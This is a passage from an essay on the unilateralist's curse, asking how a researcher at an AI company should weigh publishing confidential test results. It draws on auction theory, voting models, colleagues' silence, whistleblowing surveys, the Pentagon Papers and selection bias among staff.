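He was right about the physics. He began experiments in Liverpool with only two assistants, and he told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that by 1941 he and his colleagues had established that a bomb was scientifically feasible. He also said they did not know what was going on in the United States or other countries, though he had guessed correctly that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. But his own experiments gave him almost no evidence about whether any of their governments would build a bomb.

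Rotblat got that evidence only after he joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in early 1944. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said the size of the American effort changed his mind about Germany. He reasoned that if a country with such resources still hadn't built a bomb, a country losing a war was very unlikely to build one first. He stayed for a while in case the Germans had found a shortcut.

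American intentions surprised him as well. He recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Near the end of that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that his fear of a German bomb had been "groundless". According to Bostrom and colleagues, he also came to think he had underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

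Scientists who agreed that the German threat had gone still disagreed about what to do. According to Rotblat, many colleagues who had joined the bomb project because of that threat stayed after it had gone. Some wanted to see whether the theory worked, some hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Rotblat's story supports only a limited conclusion, because he told it decades later and a decision based on a false belief can still have been reasonable at the time. Bostrom and colleagues, who credit him with setting off the British project, think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation. But the case separates the two kinds of estimate unusually well. Information about industry, intelligence and politics, which more fission experiments would not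 have provided, eventually corrected his view of Germany.

### Auctions with one informed bidder

Economists have worked out how unequal information affects the winner's curse in auctions. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) gives the standard result, which is that when one bidder knows more than the others about what the object is worth, the less-informed bidders make no profit on average.

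Suppose an oil lease is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $100 million. One firm knows the exact value, and its rival knows only that the average is $50 million. If the rival always bids $50 million, the informed firm bids slightly more when the lease is worth more than that and otherwise stays out. The rival therefore wins only leases worth $50 million or less. These are worth $25 million on average, so it loses an average of $25 million on each.

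The less-informed firm can't solve the problem by never bidding. The informed firm would then offer the lowest price the seller accepts, and the less-informed firm could win good leases by offering a little more. Hendricks and Porter (2006) explain in *An Empirical Perspective on Auctions* that the less-informed firm has to bid some of the time, and unpredictably, so that the informed firm can't just outbid it by a dollar whenever the lease is worth it. In this example, with no minimum price, the informed firm bids half of what each lease is worth. It earns about $17 million per auction on average, while the less-informed firm breaks even.

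Real oil companies did much the same. Hendricks and Porter, in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (1988), examined US government sales of leases off the coasts of Louisiana and Texas between 1959 and 1969. The leases lay next to tracts where somebody had already found oil or gas. Firms that owned a neighbouring tract knew the geology from drilling there, while other firms relied on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe. The neighbours' bidding predicted how profitable a lease would be, and the other firms' bidding added almost nothing to the prediction.

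Hendricks and Porter's later figures, in *Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions* (1993), cover sales up to 1973. Neighbouring firms made an average net profit of $5.03 million on each of the 75 leases they won, in 1972 dollars. Other firms made an average of $0.99 million on each of their 49, which was not significantly different from zero. These other firms lost an average of $1.85 million on the twelve leases for which no neighbour had bid, because the neighbours had used their knowledge of the ground to decide which leases to avoid.

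These results are good evidence that private information can be very valuable, and that people without it should be wary of trusting their own estimates over those of people who have it. They are less helpful to an insider acting alone. The neighbour's drilling data were about what it was buying, and once it knew how much oil was there, it knew most of what it needed, because oil was easy to sell. The researcher's test results are about the model, but she has to judge how much good or harm publishing them would do. A firm that overbid also lost its own money, whereas most of the harm from a mistaken disclosure would fall on other people.

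The leases also differ from the researcher's case in that the informed firms apparently coordinated. Most of the leases had more than one informed neighbour, and competition between those neighbours should have wiped out most of their profits, but it didn't. Fewer than a quarter of the 74 leases with several neighbouring firms attracted bids from more than one of them. Government rules did not forbid this coordination, and Hendricks and Porter suggest that the firms may already have formed joint ventures to manage the oil they shared. Because the neighbours behaved like a single bidder, their profits are evidence about informed people who decide together. Thirty insiders who each decide separately have the same kind of information but aren't protected by coordination.

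### Voters who do better to abstain

A similar argument applies to elections. In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996), Feddersen and Pesendorfer asked why people already in the polling booth leave parts of the ballot blank. They argued that an uninformed voter can be better off leaving the choice to people who know more, even when voting is no burden and she has a definite opinion.

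In their example, voters choose between the status quo and a new policy. If the policy's cost is high, everybody prefers the status quo, and if it is low, everybody prefers the new policy. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is high. Suppose all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo because it is probably better. One of their votes can then change the result only if some other people have voted for the new policy. Only informed voters who know that the cost is low would do so, which means an uninformed voter's vote is wrong whenever it changes the result.

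Switching to the new policy doesn't work either, because if all the uninformed voters switched, each of them would want to switch back. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide the outcome and choose correctly. In general, an uninformed voter with no fixed loyalty who is torn between the two options strictly prefers abstaining to voting for either. When one side has more loyal supporters, some uninformed voters do better to vote for the other side to offset that advantage.

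People seem able to follow this reasoning, at least in a laboratory. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey varied how much voters knew and how many partisans there were. Their subjects behaved much as the theory predicts and did not simply vote on their first impressions.

The informed voters in the model know the truth with certainty and want the same thing as the uninformed independents. Neither is guaranteed when an AI researcher disagrees with her company, so the model doesn't show that everyone else should leave the decision to her. *Information and Voting* (McMurray 2009) lets the quality of voters' information vary and finds that only the least informed should abstain. A substantial share of the others still contribute something by voting, however many experts there are. By that standard, a regulator who has never seen the test results but knows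 how enforcement works should take part in the decision.

The larger difference is that uninformed voters who abstain leave the choice to a majority of informed voters, whereas deferring to insiders who can each act alone leaves it to whichever insider is most eager to act.

The researcher is also an informed voter on only one of her two questions. She knows more than officials do about how the model behaves, but probably less about how a government would respond to publication. On that second question, the voting argument implies that she should hold back and let better-informed people decide. But unlike abstaining voters, she can't assume that the people she defers to have the information they need, because the officials who understand the likely response may never have seen the test results.

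## Reading the inaction of colleagues who saw the same evidence

None of the twenty-nine colleagues who have read the researcher's test results has published them. Since she and they have the same evidence, the unilateralist's curse again applies to the thirty of them in its original form. She also has their inaction to weigh. They may think publication would be harmful, in which case twenty-nine people who know what she knows disagree with her. Or they may agree with her but fear for their jobs.

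### The decisive case

The researcher's choice is decisive only if nobody else publishes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had already used this idea of a decisive choice to explain why uninformed voters abstain, and in 1998 they applied it to juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If eleven people who heard the same evidence would convict, she has some reason to doubt her own view.

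*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the argument to scientists who must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, one paper is enough to release the secret, and all the scientists want what is best for everyone. Each forms her own impression of whether publication would be good. Suppose there are fifteen scientists and each impression is right 75% of the time.

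Publishing whenever one's own impression is favourable is not an equilibrium, an arrangement in which nobody can improve matters by changing only her own behaviour. A scientist with a favourable impression has odds of 3 to 1 that publication is good. But her choice matters only if the other fourteen keep quiet, which under this rule means that their impressions are all unfavourable. Each unfavourable impression divides the odds by 3, so fourteen of them turn 3 to 1 into about 1 to 1.6 million, and she would do better to stay silent.

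A rule of permanent silence fails too. If nobody ever published, whatever they thought, the others' silence would contain no information about their impressions. A scientist with a favourable impression could then trust her 3 to 1 and publish. But the others could reason the same way, which leads back to the first rule.

The solution is for people with favourable impressions to act only some of the time. Call that chance q. A colleague then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75q if publication is good and 1 − 0.25q if it is bad. In equilibrium, fourteen silences together must exactly cancel one favourable impression:

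3 × [(1 − 0.75q) / (1 − 0.25q)]^14 = 1

Someone with a favourable impression should act about 14.5% of the time, or roughly one time in seven. Real people wouldn't pick a random number, but they could get a similar effect by acting only on unusually strong evidence, as in Bostrom and colleagues' calculation with raised thresholds.

This caution only partly solves the problem. If all fifteen scientists acted on their impressions, they would publish a harmful discovery 98.7% of the time. With the equilibrium rule, they publish it 42.6% of the time and fail to publish a beneficial one 17.7% of the time. These rates hardly change as the group grows. One scientist deciding for everybody would be wrong 25% of the time, while a majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong 1.7% of the time. People who can talk to each other therefore have little reason to guess what the others' silence means.

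Some evidence suggests that people can reason this way. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites experiments in which individual jurors voted strategically under a unanimity rule, as theory predicts, although the theory was worse at predicting the verdicts of whole juries.

### How many silent colleagues outweigh an insider

The scientists in that example are all equally good judges. An insider may reply that she is a better judge than her colleagues. Suppose the researcher ran the tests herself and is right 95% of the time about whether publication would be good, while her colleagues are right 75% of the time. If the odds were even beforehand, her favourable view raises them to 19 to 1 in favour of publication.

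If her colleagues always act on a favourable view, each silent one must have an unfavourable view, and his silence divides her odds that publication is good by 3. After two silent colleagues the odds are still about 2 to 1, and a third takes them below even, to 19 to 27. But if a colleague with a favourable view would act only one time in ten, he stays silent 92.5% of the time when publication is good and 97.5% of the time when it is bad. His silence then multiplies her odds by only 0.949, and it takes 56 such colleagues to bring them below even.

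| Chance that a colleague who favours publication acts | Each silent colleague multiplies her odds by | Silent colleagues needed to outweigh her | Her probability after 29 silent colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 3 | almost zero |
| 50% | 0.714 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.867 | 21 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.949 | 56 | 80% |
| 1% | 0.995 | 586 | 94% |

So after the same twenty-nine silences, she could be nearly certain that she is right or nearly certain that she is wrong, depending on how readily her colleagues act on what they think. Even 80% confidence that she is right may not be enough to justify publishing. If a mistaken publication would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, publishing only breaks even at 80%.

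She can learn something about her colleagues' readiness to act from their silence. If twenty-nine people acted on every favourable impression, the chance that none of them would mistakenly publish something harmful is only about 1 in 4,000. So when a large group has stayed silent for a long time, its members probably seldom act on their impressions. Suppose she first thought it equally likely that her colleagues always act on a favourable view or that they do so one time in a hundred. After twenty-nine silences she should be almost sure that they rarely act, and her odds would still be about 16 to 1. This favours the insider, provided that her colleagues have had time to act, since a week's silence is much weaker evidence of reluctance.

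These figures assume that the colleagues judge independently. If all twenty-nine formed one shared impression from the same summary of the results, together they count as one person who is right 75% of the time. Their silence could not push her odds below about 6 to 1, however ready they were to act. The figures also assume even odds at the start. If she began at 1 to 4, like the outsider in the earlier example, her own view would raise the odds only to 4.75 to 1. The silence of two colleagues who always act on their views would then outweigh her view, as would the silence of thirty who act one time in ten.

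The 95% is the most doubtful assumption, because her colleagues may be able to judge how others would respond to publication as well as she can. If she is right only 75% of the time about the whole step, her odds start at 3 to 1. The inaction of 29 colleagues who each act one time in ten then lowers her confidence to about 39%. She could stay just as confident in the test results while accepting that her colleagues' inaction is a reason to doubt the value of publishing them.

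### Why staff at AI companies stay silent

Some silent colleagues agree with the company. The insiders Mills interviewed for Axios were divided, and some thought the problems with unreleased models could be fixed. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which nearly one in four AI workers said their company overstated what its AI could do, but the rest did not say this.

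The same survey found much more silence from fear. According to Mousicos, 82% of the workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked for their reasons, 42% mentioned being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity. These answers show that people who stay silent often have a concern, but not what share of all silence comes from fear, because someone who kept quiet out of agreement would not have been counted. People who are afraid to raise a doubt in a meeting are also very unlikely to publish confidential results, which is a far bigger step.

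Other colleagues may do nothing because they can't tell whether the evidence is alarming, which is different from judging it harmless. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin non-profit that supports worried staff at AI companies, surveyed employees of the leading developers. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the group's founder, Karl Koch, the host said about half of respondents lacked confidence in their ability to tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Most didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and none was confident that regulators would understand a concern, let alone act on it effectively. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these figures may not be typical.

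In the model, a colleague with no opinion has the same effect as one who never read the results. If each of the researcher's colleagues independently has a 50% chance of being in one of these two positions, and otherwise always acts on a favourable view, the 50% row of the table applies. She therefore needs to know how many people understood the results, and a list of who opened the document won't show that.

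Contracts and money have silenced people who had definite opinions. In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. According to AIWI, that was 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites an estimate that similar terms had bound more than 500 former employees, so it would have been a serious mistake to read their silence as approval.

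OpenAI has since dropped that policy, as The Information reported, so the silence of people leaving the company now should count for somewhat more. But a person who would lose $2 million by speaking still has to be very sure that speaking is worthwhile. His silence shows that he isn't that sure, but he could still think publication more likely good than bad.

Sayidali and colleagues explain that American whistleblower protections at private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the gravest AI risks aren't illegal. California's law protects safety disclosures only where the danger is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken.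 An employee who read the current rules could reasonably conclude that they don't cover the researcher's test results.

Companies have made some effort to reassure staff. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a policy that it said protects employees' rights to raise concerns, including about AI safety. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the policy offered few specific guarantees, that most staff could lose their jobs and future payouts at any time, and that the reporting channels ran through the legal team that would also defend the company. A policy also has no effect on employees who don't trust it or haven't read it. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish such policies, felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures.

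Employees also watch what happens to each other. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) gives both his account and the company's, which was that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Whoever was right, colleagues who read about the firings had a new reason to be careful, so silence after the firings is weaker evidence of agreement than silence before them.

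Some colleagues may be waiting for someone else to act first. The fifteen-scientist example shows how common this could be even among people who are neither frightened nor selfish. If publication is in fact good and everyone follows the equilibrium rule, about 72% of those who stay silent privately favour it. A workplace whose members take the unilateralist's curse seriously will contain many such people, and the more closely they follow the principle of conformity, the less anyone can learn from their inaction.

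Colleagues' inaction can be even weaker evidence when one insider is exceptionally well informed. Suppose one of fifteen people is right 95% of the time and the others are right 75% of the time. The others know this, and they know that she will act if she thinks it best. If she doesn't act, her view against acting outweighs any one colleague's view in favour, so the others do best to leave the decision to her. Because they are deferring to her, their inaction reveals nothing about what they think, and she would be wrong to wait for their support.

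Finally, colleagues who appear to have done nothing may have acted privately. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies, all of whom had tried internal channels first. It also found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders had spoken anonymously through journalists. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since in one of those cases OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages to work out who could have leaked. AIWI chose its cases from more than seventy and they aren't a random sample, but they show that people can object without their colleagues knowing, and one of the researcher's colleagues may already have written to the board.

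Staff have been far more willing to take steps that reveal no secrets. In July 2026 employees of several large AI companies publicly asked the US government to slow the technology down, and WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reported that vice presidents at Meta and Google supported them. By October, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, had described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies. The researcher can learn more from whether her colleagues took these less risky steps than from their failure to publish. If several of them have signed public letters about AI risk but none has even asked a manager about these results, fear explains their inaction less well. They may have read the results and found them less alarming than she did.

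AIWI is running a newer survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people have, how they evaluate them and what stops them from speaking. Answers about how staff evaluate concerns would be especially useful here, because they could help distinguish employees who disagree with a warning from those who are afraid to give one.

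### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it and given it to the newspaper. The papers revealed how hopeless the military situation was. Yet, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, if the officials cleared to read them had voted on whether Ellsberg should release them, they would presumably have said no, which is awkward for the principle of conformity.

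The decisive-case argument doesn't clearly give the same answer. It treats colleagues' silence as evidence, so a person can ask how good that evidence is, whereas someone who defers to an imagined vote has to accept the result whatever the voters' reasons are. The cleared officials risked their careers and possibly prison if they leaked, so few would have acted even if they had favoured leaking. Some also had a personal interest in secrecy. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that most of those who chose not to leak had been involved in what the papers revealed. The model requires honest estimates of the common good, and officials protecting themselves were not giving one. Their inaction should have moved Ellsberg much less than the same number of free and disinterested judgments against leaking.

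Bostrom and colleagues suggest letting more people vote instead. They consider including everyone competent to judge the step or everyone it would affect. In the 2013 version, they noted that the American public and opponents of the war, who might have valued the leak most, had no access to the papers. But a wider vote can also stop an insider. In one of their examples, two of the three people able to take a step favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it.

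They also see reasons to leave some people out of the vote, but they do not settle who should be included. If one of five countries would go ahead with a project whatever the vote, it seems unfair to let that country help bind the other four. An insider who has already decided to publish has a similarly weak claim to be consulting anybody. Since the question of who should vote is left open, an insider has considerable room to choose voters who will agree with her. Her choice is more convincing if she would make the same one when she expected to lose.

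The working paper raises a further worry about votes within a powerful group. Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if any one of them withdrew. If each boss defers to the others, the cartel survives. The point applies to any group with something to hide from the people it affects, which could include an AI company even though it is not a criminal cartel. If everyone in the group defers to a majority of its members, the secret is kept even when it should be disclosed.

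### Imagining how informed outsiders would vote

An insider can also ask how an imagined public would vote, as Bostrom and colleagues proposed for their HIV experts. This public knows the secret and votes on whether to release it in the real world, where few people know it. If the voters instead imagined a world where everyone already knew the secret, they would have nothing to decide.

The method works well in the case that inspired it. Someone who understood how to make HIV spread through the air could see at once what an attacker might do with the instructions. Publication might also help people developing defences, but most informed voters would plausibly prefer to give the details to a few of those people privately. An expert can reach that conclusion without a precise forecast of public opinion.

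It also does better than a vote of cleared officials in the Ellsberg case. His imagined voters would be citizens who had read the history of the war while their neighbours had not. They would have no careers to protect, and many would have relatives of military age. They might still disagree about whether a leak would shorten the war or damage the country's security, but they would be deciding on the public's behalf.

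The researcher's case is harder because she has to decide what her voters know. If they know only the test results, they may vote to publish because they haven't seen other tests that could put those results in context. If they know everything the executives know, she can't predict their vote, because she doesn't have that information herself. They would also need some understanding of how governments and rival companies would respond, which she may understand no better than they do.

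An insider who imagines a vote among her colleagues has to supply their opinions herself. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, and they expect an imagined vote to reduce the curse only somewhat when predictions are poor. In their basic model's example of a harmful step worth −1, a real majority vote among five independent people is wrong 3.1% of the time. If one person imagines the other four and gives them all her own view, the result is wrong 15.9% of the time, the same as if she had decided alone, however many voters she imagines.

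She also can't assume that informed voters would agree, as the disagreements over Anthropic's internal data showed. The method is most useful for finding steps that informed outsiders would clearly reject, since a person who can't imagine a majority in favour has good reason to stop.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have long argued about what a person should do when an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and competent as she is, reaches a different conclusion. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by repeating her own sum, since that sum is what they disagree about.

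His general principle, Independence, is that she must judge the other person's reliability on grounds that don't depend on her own disputed reasoning. When the insider disagrees with the public, her objection that outsiders haven't read the results passes this test, because it is true whether or not she has interpreted them correctly. When she disagrees with colleagues who have read them, she needs a different independent reason, such as that she designed the test or that they had only an hour with the document. She can't say that their failure to be alarmed proves they are bad judges of alarming evidence.

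Jennifer Lackey gives more weight to what people know about themselves. A person can usually tell that she is sober, attentive and not joking, but she can't be as sure about someone else. Lackey's point applies best to extreme cases. If a colleague sincerely denies that two and two make four, it is reasonable to conclude that something has gone wrong with him, because the belief was so well supported before he denied it.

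An insider has some personal information of this kind, since she may know that she checked the results twice and has no quarrel with her manager. This could justify standing firm on a simple fact, such as whether a safeguard was switched off on a certain day. It helps her much less in judging whether publication would do more good than harm, because competent people get such questions wrong even when they are sober, careful and honest. She also can't infer from her own care that her colleagues were careless.

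Both philosophers discuss people who have said what they think, which the silent colleagues have not done. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which Bostrom and colleagues discuss, also applies only when people know each other's opinions. Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree if each one's current probability is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The researcher knows only that her colleagues have not published, which is compatible with almost any opinion about the results. She would need to find out whether they disagree with her before treating them as twenty-nine peers who do.

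### When people already conform too much

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the broadest objection to deferring to colleagues, that people already defer too much. According to the essay, individuals are already held back by loyalty to friends, the instinct to go along with a group, and punishments that range from a lost promotion to execution, and a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

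The examples of Tubman and Petrov are less damaging to the theory than they seem. Slaveholders were not trying to serve the common good, so Tubman had no reason to treat their opposition as an honest judgment of it. Petrov was the officer on duty and had to judge for himself, so he was not the most eager of many people who could each have acted. People also remember successful dissenters better than unsuccessful ones. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that acting alone may have produced a few spectacular successes and a larger number of forgotten failures.

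"The Unilateralist's Curse" (2013) concedes that its principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. It also accepts that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Where such deference persists, removing the curse alone could make decisions worse. The paper suggests that the pressure to defer has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment, but the Movchan figures suggest that plenty of it remains in the AI industry.

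In the fifteen-scientist example, scientists should ideally act on about 14.5% of their favourable impressions. If fear has already cut that to 1%, a beneficial step goes ahead only 10.7% of the time and a harmful one 3.7% of the time. A scientist in that group who has a favourable impression has little reason to discount it further, because her odds in the decisive case are still about 2.8 to 1. Adding a principle of conformity would prevent few mistakes and make the group miss even more good opportunities.

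An insider can't assume that her workplace is like this, and it may be true for some steps but not others. The same employees may be too frightened to disclose a document but quite free to sign an open letter. Fear is also a poor guide to who should act. It can stop someone with excellent evidence and a family to support, yet do little to deter a colleague with weaker evidence and less to lose.

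## Allowing for who joins, stays and speaks out

A company's staff can be badly wrong about the company on average, even if each of them judged it as carefully as everybody else did. Suppose many people estimate how important an AI company's work is. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but only people whose estimates are more than 1.5 too high find the work important enough to join. About one person in fifteen joins, and the average recruit's estimate is 1.94 too high.

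Everyone in this example reasoned soundly and made an honest estimate, but people then sorted themselves by their errors when they decided whether to join. The recruits also agree with each other much more than the public does (the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.39), because the people who would have disagreed stayed away. A newcomer may feel reassured that everyone in the office shares her view, but this kind of sorting would produce the same agreement even if that view were false.

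Real recruits may be less wrong than this, partly because they may correct for their own errors. If the true importance of companies also varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of zero, half the variance in people's estimates is error. A person who knows this should halve her estimate before deciding whether to join. Among people who join after doing so, the halved estimates are right on average.

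People also join for reasons unrelated to importance. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes true believers, people hoping to profit from the company's stock-market listing, and effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible. If these other motives varied as much as beliefs and counted equally in the decision to join, and one person in fifteen still joined, the average recruit's error would fall from 1.94 to 1.37. Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion, so money is probably a stronger motive there than it used to be.

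The public may also be wrong. If most people underrate the company by 1 because they have never looked into it, the same recruits overrate it by only 0.94, and if most underrate it by 2, the recruits are almost exactly right. Joe Carlsmith's career shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. In 2019 he joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and later led its team investigating a set of hypotheses that someone there had summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to the company to help design the character of its model Claude. He had studied the danger for almost seven years by then, so Anthropic's secrets can't explain why he took it seriously, and his view wasn't just a random error either.

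### Overoptimism without bad reasoning

The same sorting can happen when one person chooses among several plans. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considered rational people who start with different beliefs about which actions will succeed and each choose the action they think most likely to work. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one they have underestimated.

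For example, suppose a person is judging five plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and her estimates of those chances have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, her favourite plan will seem to her to have a 62% chance, or 65% if there are ten plans. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, except that Bostrom and colleagues considered several people judging one action, and here one person judges several.

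Several other apparent biases follow from this. Each person believes the others have chosen worse actions than hers, so she expects to do better than them. She credits her choice if her plan succeeds, but blames outside circumstances if it fails, because she still thinks the plan was good. She also overestimates how precise her estimates are. Van den Steen showed that rational people can have these habits, even though they look like vanity.

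His result depends on people starting from different beliefs. If everyone started from the same beliefs and knew how unreliable their impressions were, each person would expect the option that looked best to her to be worse than it looked, and would lower her estimate of it. An insider choosing between a talk with her manager, a letter to the board, resignation and publication should do the same, and should lower her estimate most if the option's consequences are hard to predict.

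### Joining, staying and acting

The public hears only from insiders who chose to join the company, stayed long enough to learn something important, and then decided to act on it.

People who think AI matters enormously are more likely to apply to an AI company, and so are people who think that company will handle it well. Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic and that the company is making things worse will probably work elsewhere. The average recruit may therefore overrate both the stakes and the company. The first error makes drastic steps look more worthwhile, and the second makes them look less necessary.

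Employers also influence who joins. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, presumably because they want people who can direct AI agents without much supervision. Such people may also be more willing to trust their own judgment over an institution's, though the study did not test this.

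Employees who trust the company are usually more likely to stay. Suppose that half of a company's 1,000 employees are alarmed by what they have seen, and that in one year 20% of them leave but only 5% of the others do. Of the 125 people who leave, 80% are alarmed. Of the 875 who remain, 46% are. A journalist who talks only to former staff and a manager who surveys only current staff will both get a distorted picture, even if everyone they ask is honest. If these rates continue for five years and nobody joins, the alarmed share of the remaining employees will fall to about 30% without anyone changing their mind.

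A company can strengthen this filter by dismissing people. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire three safety researchers, its remaining staff are a little less likely to include people willing to take their concerns outside the company. Some alarmed employees still stay because they think they can do more good from inside.

Selection by who acts usually has the opposite effect, because the person who takes a drastic step is the one who values it most. If joining and staying have made all thirty readers of the researcher's test results underrate publication by 0.5, the highest of their estimates will still be about 1.5 too high on average. If publication is harmful, with V* at −1, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 87%, compared with 99.4% if they had no bias. In a group of thirty, the bias towards trust reduces the curse but leaves most of it in place.

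The selection effect of who speaks out is the unilateralist's curse. An insider who has already discounted her estimate for the number of others who could act should not discount it again because people who speak out are unusual. She should allow separately for who joins and who stays, since both can shift all insiders' estimates in the same direction.

### How much bias cancels better information

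Halving a person's random error cuts her chance of wrongly taking a step with V* = −1 from 15.9% to 2.3%. But suppose that selection has also made her overrate the step by 0.5. A random error of just over 0.5, which is now one standard deviation for her, is then enough to lift her estimate above zero. Her risk returns to 15.9%, the same as for an uninformed person without the bias. At least one of five such insiders would take the harmful step 57.8% of the time, the same as for five uninformed people without the bias.

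The break-even point is easy to work out for other cases. Write |V*| for the size of the harm without its minus sign. An unbiased outsider goes wrong when her random error exceeds |V*|, and a biased insider goes wrong when hers exceeds |V*| minus the bias. Their risks are equal when those two distances are the same number of standard deviations, which gives

bias = |V*| × (1 − insider's error ÷ outsider's error)

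where each person's error is the standard deviation of her random errors. The table shows the bias that cancels the insider's advantage when the outsider's error is 1.

| Insider's error | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The top row describes someone who knows all the facts about a model when those facts account for only 30% of the variance in people's errors about the step. At V* = −1, a bias of 0.16 cancels her advantage over an outsider. The average recruit in the first example overrated the company's importance by 1.94. That error concerns a different question, but if a twelfth of it carried over to her view of the step, her extra knowledge would no longer make her safer than an outsider. It takes a much larger bias to cancel good information about a very harmful step.

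Bias also changes how much other people can learn from an insider's verdict. If a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, a favourable verdict from an unbiased insider with halved errors has a likelihood ratio of about 43. With a bias of 0.5 towards acting, the ratio falls to 6.3, only slightly above the 5.3 for an ordinary outsider. But if the same biased insider advises against the step, the likelihood ratio against it is more than 600, because she rejected it despite leaning towards it.

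By contrast, support for acting against the company is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who trusts her employer too much. If she has a bias of 0.5 against acting, her support has a likelihood ratio of more than 600. That figure assumes normally distributed errors and would be lower if people made very large mistakes more often. Even so, a loyal, long-serving employee who turns against her company deserves more attention than someone who arrived expecting the worst, if their evidence is equally good.

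Talking to colleagues who share a bias helps only while the bias is smaller than the harm. Suppose an insider whose random errors are halved also has a bias that makes her overrate a step by 1.2 when V* is −1. She favours the harmful step 66% of the time. If five people like her average their independent estimates, the group favours it 81% of the time, because averaging shrinks the random errors that would sometimes have led them to reject it.

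### Anthropic's surveys of its staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Some of that gap may come from what staff see at work, and some from who chooses to work there.

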